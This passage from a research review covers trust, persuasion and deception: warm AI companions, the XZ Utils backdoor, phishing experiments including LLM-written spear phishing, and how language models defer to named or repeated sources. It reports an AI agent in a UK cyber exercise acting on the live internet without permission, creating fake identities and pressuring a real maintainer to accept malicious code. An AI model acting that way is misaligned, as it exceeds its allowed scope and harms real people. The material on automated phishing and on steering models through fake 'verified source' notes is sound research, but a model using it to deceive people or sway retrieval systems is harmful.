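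Repeated contact did not strengthen every part of the relationship. Warm versions were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Participants' feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. Their sadness at the end of a week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. This sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions. A month of conversations with a warm model did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health compared with a cold one.

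After four weeks of conversations, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, with odds about twice as high as after a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the four-week or single-session trial, so this difference may not be due to repeated contact. Warmth increased the wish for future companionship after four weeks but had no detectable effect on people who had talked to the AI once. However, the first group answered immediately after their last session and the second after a month without contact, so any effect in the second group could have faded.

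These outcomes measure attachment, and a person can be attached to an adviser without following its advice. Kirk and colleagues also measured persuasion. Every week, participants and the AI discussed whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, whether to continue with the study, and a moral dilemma. In the political conversations, the AI argued for one side, and participants rated their support before and after. The researchers left the analysis of persuasion to a separate paper. The closest published result is the 2.7-point difference in reliance, which is self-reported.

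Even the persuasion results may not isolate the effect of warmth, because the steering vector also affected sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants. On a standard test, the sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. Participants given a warmer version probably also got one that agreed with them more often, and people may trust an adviser for either reason.

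### Whether influence grows with contact

Jones and colleagues' experiment comparing GPT-5 with human advisers offers some evidence on whether influence grows with contact, although it lasted only one session. GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with in the first conversation and 90% in the fifth, after four correct answers, but this difference could be due to chance. However, GPT-5 argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the fifth. In a fairer comparison, chosen after the results were known, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%, which just reached statistical significance. A good record may therefore increase a model's influence, but GPT-5 already had most of its influence in the first conversation.

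Another of their experiments suggests that people can learn to trust an assistant from its record, without any rapport. Some participants never talked to the assistant and saw only a line stating which answer was correct. When they received feedback, 25% followed a final false hint from an assistant that had always been right, and 6% followed one from an assistant that had always been wrong, compared with 67% and 21% of participants who talked with the assistant. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive, but on the main measure it did not significantly increase the advantage of a good record.

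In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) studied 770 Italian participants who each had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. Participants rated their trust in language models before each conversation. Afterwards, they reported how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how they would divide a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity. Researchers can use these data to test whether trust one week predicts persuasion the next.

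A rise over the four weeks would still be hard to interpret. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the researchers kept only those who completed every session. If people who disliked or distrusted the models were more likely to drop out, those who remained would be unusually receptive. They also all had the same number of conversations, so the researchers could not separate the effect of contact from the effect of other events during the month.

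Persuasion can have a lasting effect without a long relationship. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people's moral judgements shifted after short conversations with a chatbot and were still different 14 days later. None of these experiments had the same sender make the same request of everyone after a randomly assigned number of conversations, which would be a better test of repeated contact.

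### Trust and pressure on software maintainers

In open-source software projects, strangers have gained or sought trust through text. Anyone can propose a change to the software, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Many maintainers are unpaid and know contributors only through code and messages.

XZ Utils is a data-compression tool included in most Linux systems, and Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack on it from public records. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, then followed it with useful work. In the spring of 2022, Collin began to receive messages from accounts under other names, complaining that the project was moving too slowly and pressing him to hand it over. He replied that it was an unpaid hobby project, that his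 capacity was limited, and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan could add code directly and publish new versions.

In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected computers. Many observers suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, though nobody has proved it. If they did, their complaints would count as a single report in the Bayesian model, but to Collin they looked like agreement among independent users. The pressure also seemed to come from different people than the help did, so it gave Collin no reason to doubt Jia Tan, who offered a way out.

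Through earlier contributions, Jia Tan had earned the right to publish code without Collin's approval, so the most harmful step, adding the backdoor, required no request. A study that counts only compliance with a final request would miss this kind of influence.

In the second case, some AI agents acted on the live internet without permission during cybersecurity exercises in July 2026. The exercises were run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In August it reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to both models, so the incident does not show how often the public versions would behave this way.

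In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to complete its exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. Scientific American reported that the agent researched the project's maintainers, then created fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

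Both cases combined false identities with pressure, but Jia Tan had also contributed useful work for over two years. The agent ran only between 25 and 28 July, so it had no time to build a comparable record. The different outcomes fit the view that pressure works better when the reader already has someone to trust. But two cases cannot establish this, because the projects, the code and the maintainers all differed. Failed attempts by people also tend to go unreported, whereas the institute was recording what its agents did.

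Reading the code was enough to stop the agent, but in the XZ case the person publishing the code was hiding the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer outside the project, discovered it after noticing that logging in to some of his test machines took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most Linux users.

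## How channel and context make a message seem genuine

Jia Tan spent two years earning trust, but most deceptive messages come from senders who have no history with the reader, so they have to look genuine at first reading. The most common kind is phishing, in which the sender uses a false identity to get the reader to follow a link, open a file, give up a password or pay money. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person or a small group.

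A reader who knows nothing about the sender can still judge whether such a sender would be likely to make this request, in this tone, through this channel and at this time. A clerk in an accounts department expects suppliers to email invoices towards the end of the month, and she pays them without much thought. If the same supplier asked for money in a private chat at midnight, the name would be familiar but the channel and time would be wrong. This test is sensible because real messages usually fit the reader's expectations, but an impostor who knows those expectations can choose a name, request, tone and time to match them.

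### Premise alignment

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this kind of fit "premise alignment". It is part of NIST's Phish Scale, which rates how hard it is to detect the simulated phishing emails that organisations send their own staff as training. NIST lists ten click rates from its research, ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%. The scale helps organisations interpret such rates, because a low one may mean that the staff were alert or that the email was unconvincing.

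The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes the scale's two components. The first is a count of cues in the email, such as spelling mistakes, a link that hides its real address, a generic greeting or time pressure. The more cues an email contains, the easier it should be to detect. The second is premise alignment, which is how well the email's story fits the recipient's role and responsibilities, the organisation's environment and current events. A false notice about an unpaid invoice fits an accounts clerk's work better than a gardener's, so the same email can be hard for one department to detect and easy for another.

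A good fit can make up for visible faults. According to the grid in Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale*, an email with many cues and high alignment is moderately difficult to detect, as is one with few cues and low alignment. However, the two components overlap. Posing as a colleague or supervisor and imitating a work process both count as cues, so they make an email score as easier to detect, but they also make the message fit. In one of the field experiments below, the emails that imitated a supervisor deceived the most people.

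### The same lure by email and on Facebook

Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, tested whether people are more likely to click a link sent by email or on Facebook. In January 2014 they sent 1,255 people, nearly all of them German university students, a message from an invented sender, who wrote that the New Year's Eve party had been great, linked to the pictures and asked the reader not to share them with anyone who had not been there. Of the 975 people who got the message by email, 194 (20%) clicked the link, compared with 119 of the 280 (42.5%) who got it on Facebook. A Facebook profile with photos and friends did not make the sender more effective than a nearly empty one.

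The researchers did not assign the channel at random. They recruited the email group through one university's mailing list and the Facebook group through student groups at several universities. They added the false senders to the Facebook group they had recruited from, because Facebook might otherwise have put the messages in a folder that gave no notification. The Facebook recipients therefore had a group in common with the sender, while the email came from an outside address. This may explain part of the difference.

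An earlier study by Benenson's group found the opposite. In the summer of 2013, 56% of 158 email recipients clicked on a similar message, compared with 38% of 240 Facebook recipients. The Facebook rates in the two studies are close, but the email rate fell from 56% to 20%. The 2013 messages greeted recipients by their first name, while the 2014 messages began only with "Hey!". Benenson and colleagues suspect that this change caused the drop. For years, people had heard security advice that genuine emails would address them by name and scams would not. Using a person's name on Facebook isn't evidence that a message is genuine, because anyone who writes to them there can see it.

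This is a hypothesis, because neither study randomised the greeting and other things had also changed. The 2013 message was about a party the previous week, and 61% of the recipients were men, compared with 28% in 2014. People who had spent New Year's Eve at home could easily see that the later message was not meant for them, but that should have reduced clicking on Facebook too, and it did not. The first name is therefore the best available explanation. Together, the studies give no reason to think people generally trust one channel more than the other.

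In a later survey, the students gave their reasons for clicking or not clicking. Of the 117 who said they had clicked, 34% mentioned curiosity, and these people generally knew that the pictures were not meant for them. Another 27% said the message fitted their situation, for example because they had been at a party with people they did not know well. The researchers had given the senders very common names, and 16% thought they might know the sender, including one who had a friend called Sabrina. Among the 502 who said they had not clicked, 51% mentioned the unknown sender, and 39% said the message did not match their New Year's Eve. Comparing the message with their own evening therefore protected some students and misled others.

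These explanations are incomplete. Only 16% of survey respondents reported clicking, whereas 25% of all recipients clicked, according to server logs. People also cannot always explain their actions.

### Personal details in a pretext

A pretext is the invented situation that gives the reader a reason to act, such as a new scheduling system or a colleague's draft plan. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how much workplace details make a pretext more convincing. In the study, 180 working adults in the United States gave their name, employer, job title and duties, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails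 failed to generate, leaving 1,436 ratings.

| Details given to the model | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Level 2: also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Level 3: also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Level 4: also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

When Francia and colleagues fitted a straight line to the four levels, each extra level made the emails 2.40 points more convincing (95% interval 1.29 to 3.51) and raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. The second figure sounds larger than it is because it refers to the odds for an individual participant. Across all responses, the share choosing to open the link rose by 11 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. The increase was also uneven, and only Level 4 differed clearly from Level 1 on both measures. Its emails were rated 7.6 points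 more convincing, about a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation.

GPT-4o chose the apparent sender of each email. Emails from a department were the least convincing (55.2), and participants would have opened the link in 31% of cases. Emails from a named person scored 59.9, and participants would have opened the link in 35% of cases. Those figures rose to 65.7 and 47% when the named person mentioned the coworker. All 300 emails in the last group were at Level 4, so Francia and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the sender.

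Subtracting those 300 emails from the Level 4 totals leaves 58, with an average rating of about 57. Participants would have opened the link in 12 of them, or 21%, which is no better than Level 1, where the model was given only the employer. The comparison is rough because it uses few emails and the model may have chosen different senders for different kinds of story. Still, it suggests that details about the coworker and the project helped mainly when a named person mentioned them.

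Participants also explained what had made their most and least convincing emails seem genuine or suspicious. Two thirds of their comments about personal details were positive, and most of the negative ones were about wrong or vague details. One participant received an email about lesson plans, which were not part of their job, and another read about an events team that their employer did not have. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative. Participants said that a colleague would have shared the document in Microsoft Teams, or that news this serious would have come by phone. People probably mention the channel only when it seems wrong, so these comments do not show that email seems suspicious in general.

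A wrong detail can hurt an impostor's credibility more than a correct one helps it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found that an automated web search produced accurate and useful information about 88% of their targets. Suppose that an impostor gets such details right 88% of the time and a real colleague 99%. A correct detail then multiplies the odds that the sender is genuine by about 1.1, which raises an undecided reader's estimate from 50% to 53%. A wrong detail divides the odds by 12, which lowers her estimate from 50% to 8%. Correct details were stronger evidence when impostors had to work hard to find them.

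The survey cannot show how many people would click in practice. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and they had just answered questions about phishing, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. But opening an imaginary link could not harm them. The survey included no genuine emails for comparison, and participants could not choose to ignore an email, as people often do. They had also supplied the details themselves, so the model had information that an outsider might not find. These conditions were the same at all four levels, so comparing the levels is more reliable than treating the 43% as a click rate. Francia and colleagues chose this design because a field test would have meant sending deceptive messages about real coworkers to real workplaces.

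### What happens in real inboxes

Researchers have sent less intrusive messages to real inboxes, with very different results. Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly students, to four groups. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked. With about 25 people per group, the true rate behind a measured 54% could be between about 35% and 71%. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports the same four rates, so it should not count as a second result.

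The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, inviting students of any subject to join a research project. It did as well as automated emails that referred to each person's own work. A relevant offer seems to have been enough for these recipients, although the groups were too small to rule out a substantial benefit from personalization.

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested three pretexts on 9,129 employees of a US university. The emails appeared to come from inside the university, as they would if an attacker had taken over a real account. A communications professional wrote one version of each email and GPT-4 wrote the other. The table combines the results for both versions.

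| Apparent sender and request | Opened the email | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 62% | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| University address, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 38% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Unknown employee, about a remote job | 51% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

The supervisor's email did best at every stage. Of those who opened each email, 35% clicked the link in the supervisor's email, 22% in the eclipse email and 9% in the job offer. More people opened the job offer than the eclipse email, but far fewer clicked its link. Whether GPT-4 or a professional wrote the text mattered much less than the pretext. GPT-4's version of the eclipse email drew more clicks than the professional's (10.3% against 6.7%), but for the other two emails, both versions did about equally well. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the sender from that of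 the request, because each sender made only one kind of request.

Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire. They agreed strongly that the internal address had led them to trust the email, with an average rating of 4.77 out of 5. Urgency averaged only 3.43. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day, so the email was well timed by coincidence. An attacker who writes to thousands of people can expect a few such coincidences without knowing anything about the recipients.

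*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of individually tailored emails, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and had language models turn the results into a profile and a phishing email, at about three cents per message. Of the 3,310 people sent one of these emails, 330 (10.0%) clicked. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether written by a person or a model. A phishing researcher also tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24 of 99 people clicked on these (24.2%, 95% interval about 17% to 34%).

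Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising phishing emails almost tripled the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information about them, who were less likely to click on generic phishing. Among employees with public information, the generic emails had an average click rate of nearly 6%, and personalisation less than doubled that rate.

The amount of information also mattered, but contrary to expectation, tailored emails were least effective for people with the longest profiles. Their click rate was 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for people with short profiles and 12.1% for those with medium-length ones. People with the longest profiles clicked on 5% to 6% of generic emails, so the personal details added almost nothing. They may have been more cautious with unexpected invitations, or the models may have made poorer use of long profiles. Czybik and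 colleagues found that the models kept less of the original wording when they had more to summarise, so they may have left out important details or introduced errors. The reactions to wrong details in Francia and colleagues' survey make this explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it.

| Message | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic (Heiding and colleagues) | Volunteers | 12% |
| Tailored by a model (Heiding and colleagues) | Volunteers | 54% |
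| Generic (Czybik and colleagues) | University staff | 4% |
| Tailored by a model (Czybik and colleagues) | University staff | 10% |
| Tailored by hand (Czybik and colleagues) | University staff | 24% |
| From a supervisor (Bethany and colleagues) | University staff | 21.5% |
| From an unknown employee (Bethany and colleagues) | University staff | 4.7% |

A large part of the difference between 10% and 54% probably comes from what recipients expected. Heiding's volunteers had just joined a study, stated their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so a research offer in that field was hardly a surprise and opening it was not much of a mistake. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the university had warned staff of a phishing exercise a week earlier and told them to delete anything suspicious. The experiment's emails also came from outside domains, while Bethany and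 colleagues imitated internal senders. That helps explain how an email that appeared to come from a supervisor, with no researched personal details, could do twice as well as one tailored by a model.

The studies also used different models. Czybik and colleagues used open models that could run on their own computers, whereas Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may be why automated emails matched human ones in one study but not the other. More capable models have since replaced these, so the advantage of hand-written emails may have shrunk. Finally, clicking a link and entering a password are different measures. In Bethany and colleagues' experiment, fewer than half of those who clicked entered any data. The 72% figure for a friend's link in the Indiana experiment counts only people who entered valid passwords, so it should be compared with the 10.9% who entered data for a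 supervisor.

### Checks that do not depend on the message

Training usually helps people judge messages better. In one comparison that Benenson and colleagues review, it raised the share of phishing emails that non-experts recognised from about 50% to between 75% and 85%. Results in companies were weaker. Most employees who clicked on a simulated phishing link did not read the training material it opened. One study found an effect after a week, while another found none after three months.

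The university that Bethany and colleagues studied already had compulsory yearly training, monthly simulated attacks and weekly warnings about current scams, yet a fifth of the staff who received the supervisor's email clicked. The study had no untrained group, so we cannot know how many would have clicked without these measures. It is also unclear why click rates on generic emails at Czybik and colleagues' university fell from 5–7% in 2024 to 4.1% for a similar email in their study. They suggest that staff may have become more aware, or that more of them may have been on holiday.

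Training can also encourage people to report suspicious emails, so that one careful reader protects the others. Bethany and colleagues cite a 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues with more than 14,000 employees of one company, which found that staff could detect suspicious emails collectively and that warnings on such emails reduced clicking. If each recipient has a 5% chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one person in a group of 50 reports it is 92%. Reporting works best when everyone receives the same email. When a model writes a different one for each person, a report about one may not help identify the rest, unless they share a link or a sending domain. People may also report tailored emails less often. In Francia and colleagues' survey, the share of non-clickers who chose to report fell from 37% at Level 1 to 28% at Level 4, while more of them deleted the email.

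Technical checks on the sender do not depend on how convincing the text is. Email authentication lets the receiving server verify that a message comes from a server authorised to send mail for the domain in its address. This stops an outsider from writing a colleague's address in the sender field. It does not stop an attacker from registering a similar domain, and it cannot detect someone who has taken over a colleague's account. The university in Bethany and colleagues' study marks mail from outside with the word "EXTERNAL". The mark is useful against outsiders, but staff who get used to it may trust unmarked mail even more, which would help an attacker with a stolen account. Other safeguards limit the damage when a reader believes a false message. A passkey, for example, is a login credential that works only on the site it was created for, so the reader cannot give it to a fake login page.

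Checking a message through a second channel gives the reader evidence that the sender did not supply. Francia and colleagues recommend treating personal details as claims to verify, using known contact methods or company portals. Suppose a reader thinks a payment request has an even chance of being genuine, and calls the colleague who seems to have sent it. If the colleague would confirm a genuine request 98% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, a confirmation raises the probability to 99%. The correct personal detail in the earlier example raised it only to 53%. But the reader has to find the phone number herself, because calling a number in the email or replying to it may reach the impostor. None of these experiments measured how often people make such calls or how many frauds the calls prevent.

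People cannot check everything this way. Benenson and colleagues point out that an employee who handles invoices all day will miss or delay real ones if she has to treat each with suspicion, and will probably ignore the advice to get her work done. They also warn that simulated attacks in the names of colleagues and managers may damage trust within an organisation, though they had no data on this. A rule that applies only to certain requests is much less disruptive. For example, a company can require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, however ordinary the email looks. The employee then does not have to decide whether the message seems suspicious, and a genuine colleague has no reason to take offence at the call.

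## How language models weigh the sources named in a text

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers questions from retrieved documents and usually has no other way to check what they say. If two passages disagree on a subject its training did not cover, the names of their sources may be the only basis for choosing between them.

### Two versions of an invented fact

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how named sources affect which of two conflicting facts a model chooses. They invented both the facts and the sources so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Each item had two tables about a fictional person, building, event or other entity. The tables differed in one detail, such as Sarah Kim's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two answers. They ran 7,440 such pairs, each in both orders because many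 models favour a table for its position.

They tested 13 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so researchers can read off the exact probability of each answer. If C is the input without sources and C′ is the same input with a source named above each table, the source preference is

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.62 when table A has the name of a government agency and table B has a social media username. The model then has a source preference of 12 percentage points for the agency, where "preference" means only this change in probability.

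All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Overall, they favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals (named people and social media users). Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Every model also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

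This order is a sensible starting point, because the invented agencies suited their subjects and a civil registry is more likely than an anonymous user to know someone's nationality. Most models rarely declined to answer, which is harder to justify. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, even when neither table had a source and nothing else favoured either answer.

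Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' answers showed the same preference as their behaviour, but more strongly. In 38, the answers showed the opposite preference. A model's answers about a source's credibility therefore only imperfectly predict how it will use that source, just as people may rate an AI assistant poorly and still follow it.

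### Why repetition can outweigh the source

The reversal that Jhang mentions when reviewing earlier work comes from the same study. Schuster and colleagues presented conflicting answers from a government agency and social media users, and supported the users' answer in three ways.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
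| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming two different users | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, but kept the government's answer when a single table named both users.

By the Bayesian standard, a second source should count if it is independent, but a copy of the first should change nothing. Suppose the agency has r = 0.8 and each user has r = 0.3, the values used earlier for a good and a doubtful source. With two equally plausible answers, the agency's answer is 83% likely to be right if one user contradicts it. A second, independent user who also contradicts it lowers that to 72%, while a copy of the first user's table leaves it at 83%. The models, however, gave a copy almost as much weight as a second user. A copy moved them by 30 points, and a second user's word moved them only about 4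 points more than that.

The models' answers therefore depended more on how often the text appeared than on how many sources supported it. People can make a similar error, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate because they have seen it before.

Schuster and colleagues first tried an instruction to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. It helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original order. They then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, which means that they continued its training on examples chosen for this purpose. The original model served as a "teacher", and a copy of it, the "student", learned to give the same answer probabilities whether or not one of the tables appeared twice. Training minimised

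L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger term penalises the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated, and the smaller one keeps its other answers close to the teacher's.

The training examples used newspapers and named people, while the test used government agencies and social media users. Schuster and colleagues combined the training with a prompt to consider the sources. When an agency contradicted a table without a source, this combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. Without repetition, the preference for the agency fell by 27.5%, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the agency contradicted a social media user, the effect of repetition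 fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

The method makes a model consistent but doesn't improve its ranking of sources, because the student model learns the teacher's ranking, whatever it is. It has also worked on only one small model, in a setting where, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, deleting the duplicate table would have solved the problem. Reworded copies in a real collection are harder to find. The size of the repetition effect in current systems is uncertain, because all 13 models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and newer generations have since replaced them.

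### Experts, friends and other models

The sources in those experiments were types of institution or person, with no stated expertise beyond what their names implied. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) labelled the sources explicitly. They gave four models yes-or-no questions followed by a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". The line named one to nine experts, friends or other language models. The reported answer was right for a random half of the questions under every label, so it was no guide to the correct answer.

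The 900 questions came from three collections. BoolQ questions each come with a passage, StrategyQA questions require several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS questions require moral judgements. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine respondents had endorsed it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% |
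| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% |

These figures overstate the influence of the line because they include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Without the line, the models got 10% to 12% of BoolQ questions wrong. Attributing the wrong answer to nine experts therefore added about 25 percentage points to the error rate, and attributing it to nine other models added about 5. The effect of citing experts is still large, given that each question comes with a passage the model can check.

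Attributing answers to "friends" did not reliably influence the models more than attributing them to other language models. With nine respondents, the two labels gave results within two points of each other in every dataset. In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models under test seldom changed their original answer, but when they did on BoolQ, they sided with the person 91% of the time if the person was described as an expert and 40% of the time if described as a friend.

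This does not show that relationships have no effect on language models. The Indiana students received messages in the names of their own friends, but here the friends were the user's. The model had no history with them, no reason to expect their goodwill and nothing to lose by disappointing them. The label indicated only that the user knew some people of unstated competence, and a reader has little reason to trust such people about the history of an Indian bank, the subject of one of the questions.

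It is also unclear whether the models trusted the experts too much. Bajaj and Tiganj made the experts' answers uninformative across the whole set of questions, but each prompt contained only one question and gave no hint of this. Based on the prompt alone, a model had reason to believe that nine experts disagreed with its answer.

The change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other) was measured for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. By Bayes' rule, this change should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Nine experts with the wrong answer moved Llama's log-odds on BoolQ by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2,900. That would be the correct response to nine independent advisers who are each right 71% of the time. Nine other models moved the log-odds by 3.70, which corresponds to advisers who are right 60% of the time, and nine friends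 moved them by 2.31, which corresponds to 56%.

None of these accuracies is absurdly high. The doubtful step is treating the nine as independent, since experts often rely on the same textbooks.

### A note from a "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found larger effects with an unnamed source. They asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, with and without a note reading "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was the wrong answer. The models replied in a sentence of their own. Without the note, Qwen3.5 correctly replied that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but with the note it replied that Ophelia is a moon of Saturn.

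| Model | Right without the note | Flip rate with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 91% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97% | 0.6% |

A single note flipped 45% to 88% of the right answers in seven of the eight models. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, but the researchers' software could interpret only about 77% of its replies. A low flip rate also doesn't by itself show good judgement, because a model that ignored every source would have one too.

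The wording of the note made a large difference in the five open-weight models. Gemma-4 answered wrongly about 13% of the time when the note was hedged ("One source suggests…"), 21% when it was more assertive, and 67% when it cited a verified source. Each version named the same wrong answer, so the models were not simply repeating the last answer they had read.

Kumar and Chopra compared this note with a user's claim that "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]". On the same questions, the verified source raised Grok-4.20's share of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, while the user raised it by one. For GPT-OSS, the increases were 79 and 21 points. The difference between source and user was small for OLMo-2 and fairly small for Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1. Kumar and Chopra point out that developers now train models against sycophancy, which may make models less likely to accept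 users' mistakes without affecting their deference to sources.

The two prompts differ in wording and order as well as in who endorses the answer. "Pretty sure" is weaker than "verified", and the source's note came before the question while the user's claim came after it. This comparison alone cannot show that models treat users and sources differently.

### Source deference and agreement with users inside the model

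Kumar and Chopra tested whether the two responses depend on the same internal process by intervening in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that Kirk and colleagues altered to make a model warmer. They averaged these lists over many prompts with a wrong source note and subtracted the average for the same questions without one. The result is a direction, a pattern of change in the numbers that accompanies the note. They found a user direction in the same way.

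Where Kirk and colleagues added a direction, Kumar and Chopra mainly removed one. With h again as the model's internal state and v as the direction, scaled to length one, the altered state is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far the state lies along the direction. Removing the part of the state along that direction is like erasing a point's east-west position on a map while keeping its north-south position. If compliance with sources depends on the direction, compliance should fall when that part is removed.

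The table shows the change in compliance with wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

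If a single process produced both kinds of compliance, removing either direction should reduce both about equally. In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing each direction mainly affected compliance with the matching cue. The result for OLMo-3.1 is less clear, because removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did.

The separation is surprising because the two directions are almost parallel. Their cosine similarity is between 0.90 and 0.995, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction encodes that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder encodes who did. They present this as an interpretation because they did not isolate the shared part.

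The directions could also have picked up differences in wording and position between the prompts. To reduce this problem, the researchers ran a second test in which they introduced the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim. They computed a new direction from the contrast between the two introductions. Shifting a model's internal state from "source" towards "user" closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance without changing the text. Shifting it the other way made the models follow the user more.

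This is better evidence that the models represent who is speaking and that this representation affects their answers. But a verified expert has higher standing than an ordinary user, so part of the contrast may be due to the speakers' credibility rather than their roles.

The method failed in two models. In OLMo-2, removing the source direction reduced compliance with the source by 65.9 points, but removing an unrelated direction, which reflects the model's usual assistant persona, reduced it by 70.1. Kumar and Chopra therefore could not attribute the effect to the source and left OLMo-2 out of their conclusion. Gemma-4 readily followed wrong sources, but the direction they found in it only tracked whether the input contained an endorsement and did not control whether the model accepted it. They could not test GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 or Gemini-3.1-Pro this way because they had no access to those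 models' activations.

Removing a related direction, computed from notes that gave right answers and notes that gave wrong ones, might serve as a safeguard. It reduced Qwen3.5's share of wrong answers on trivia with a wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. The share fell by 16 to 30 points in GPT-OSS and the two OLMo models, but by only 3 in Gemma-4. Kumar and Chopra found no loss of accuracy on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, but their samples were so small that they could have missed a loss of 6 to 14 points. They also did not check whether the altered models still accept correct information from a source, which models must do for the documents they are given to be useful.

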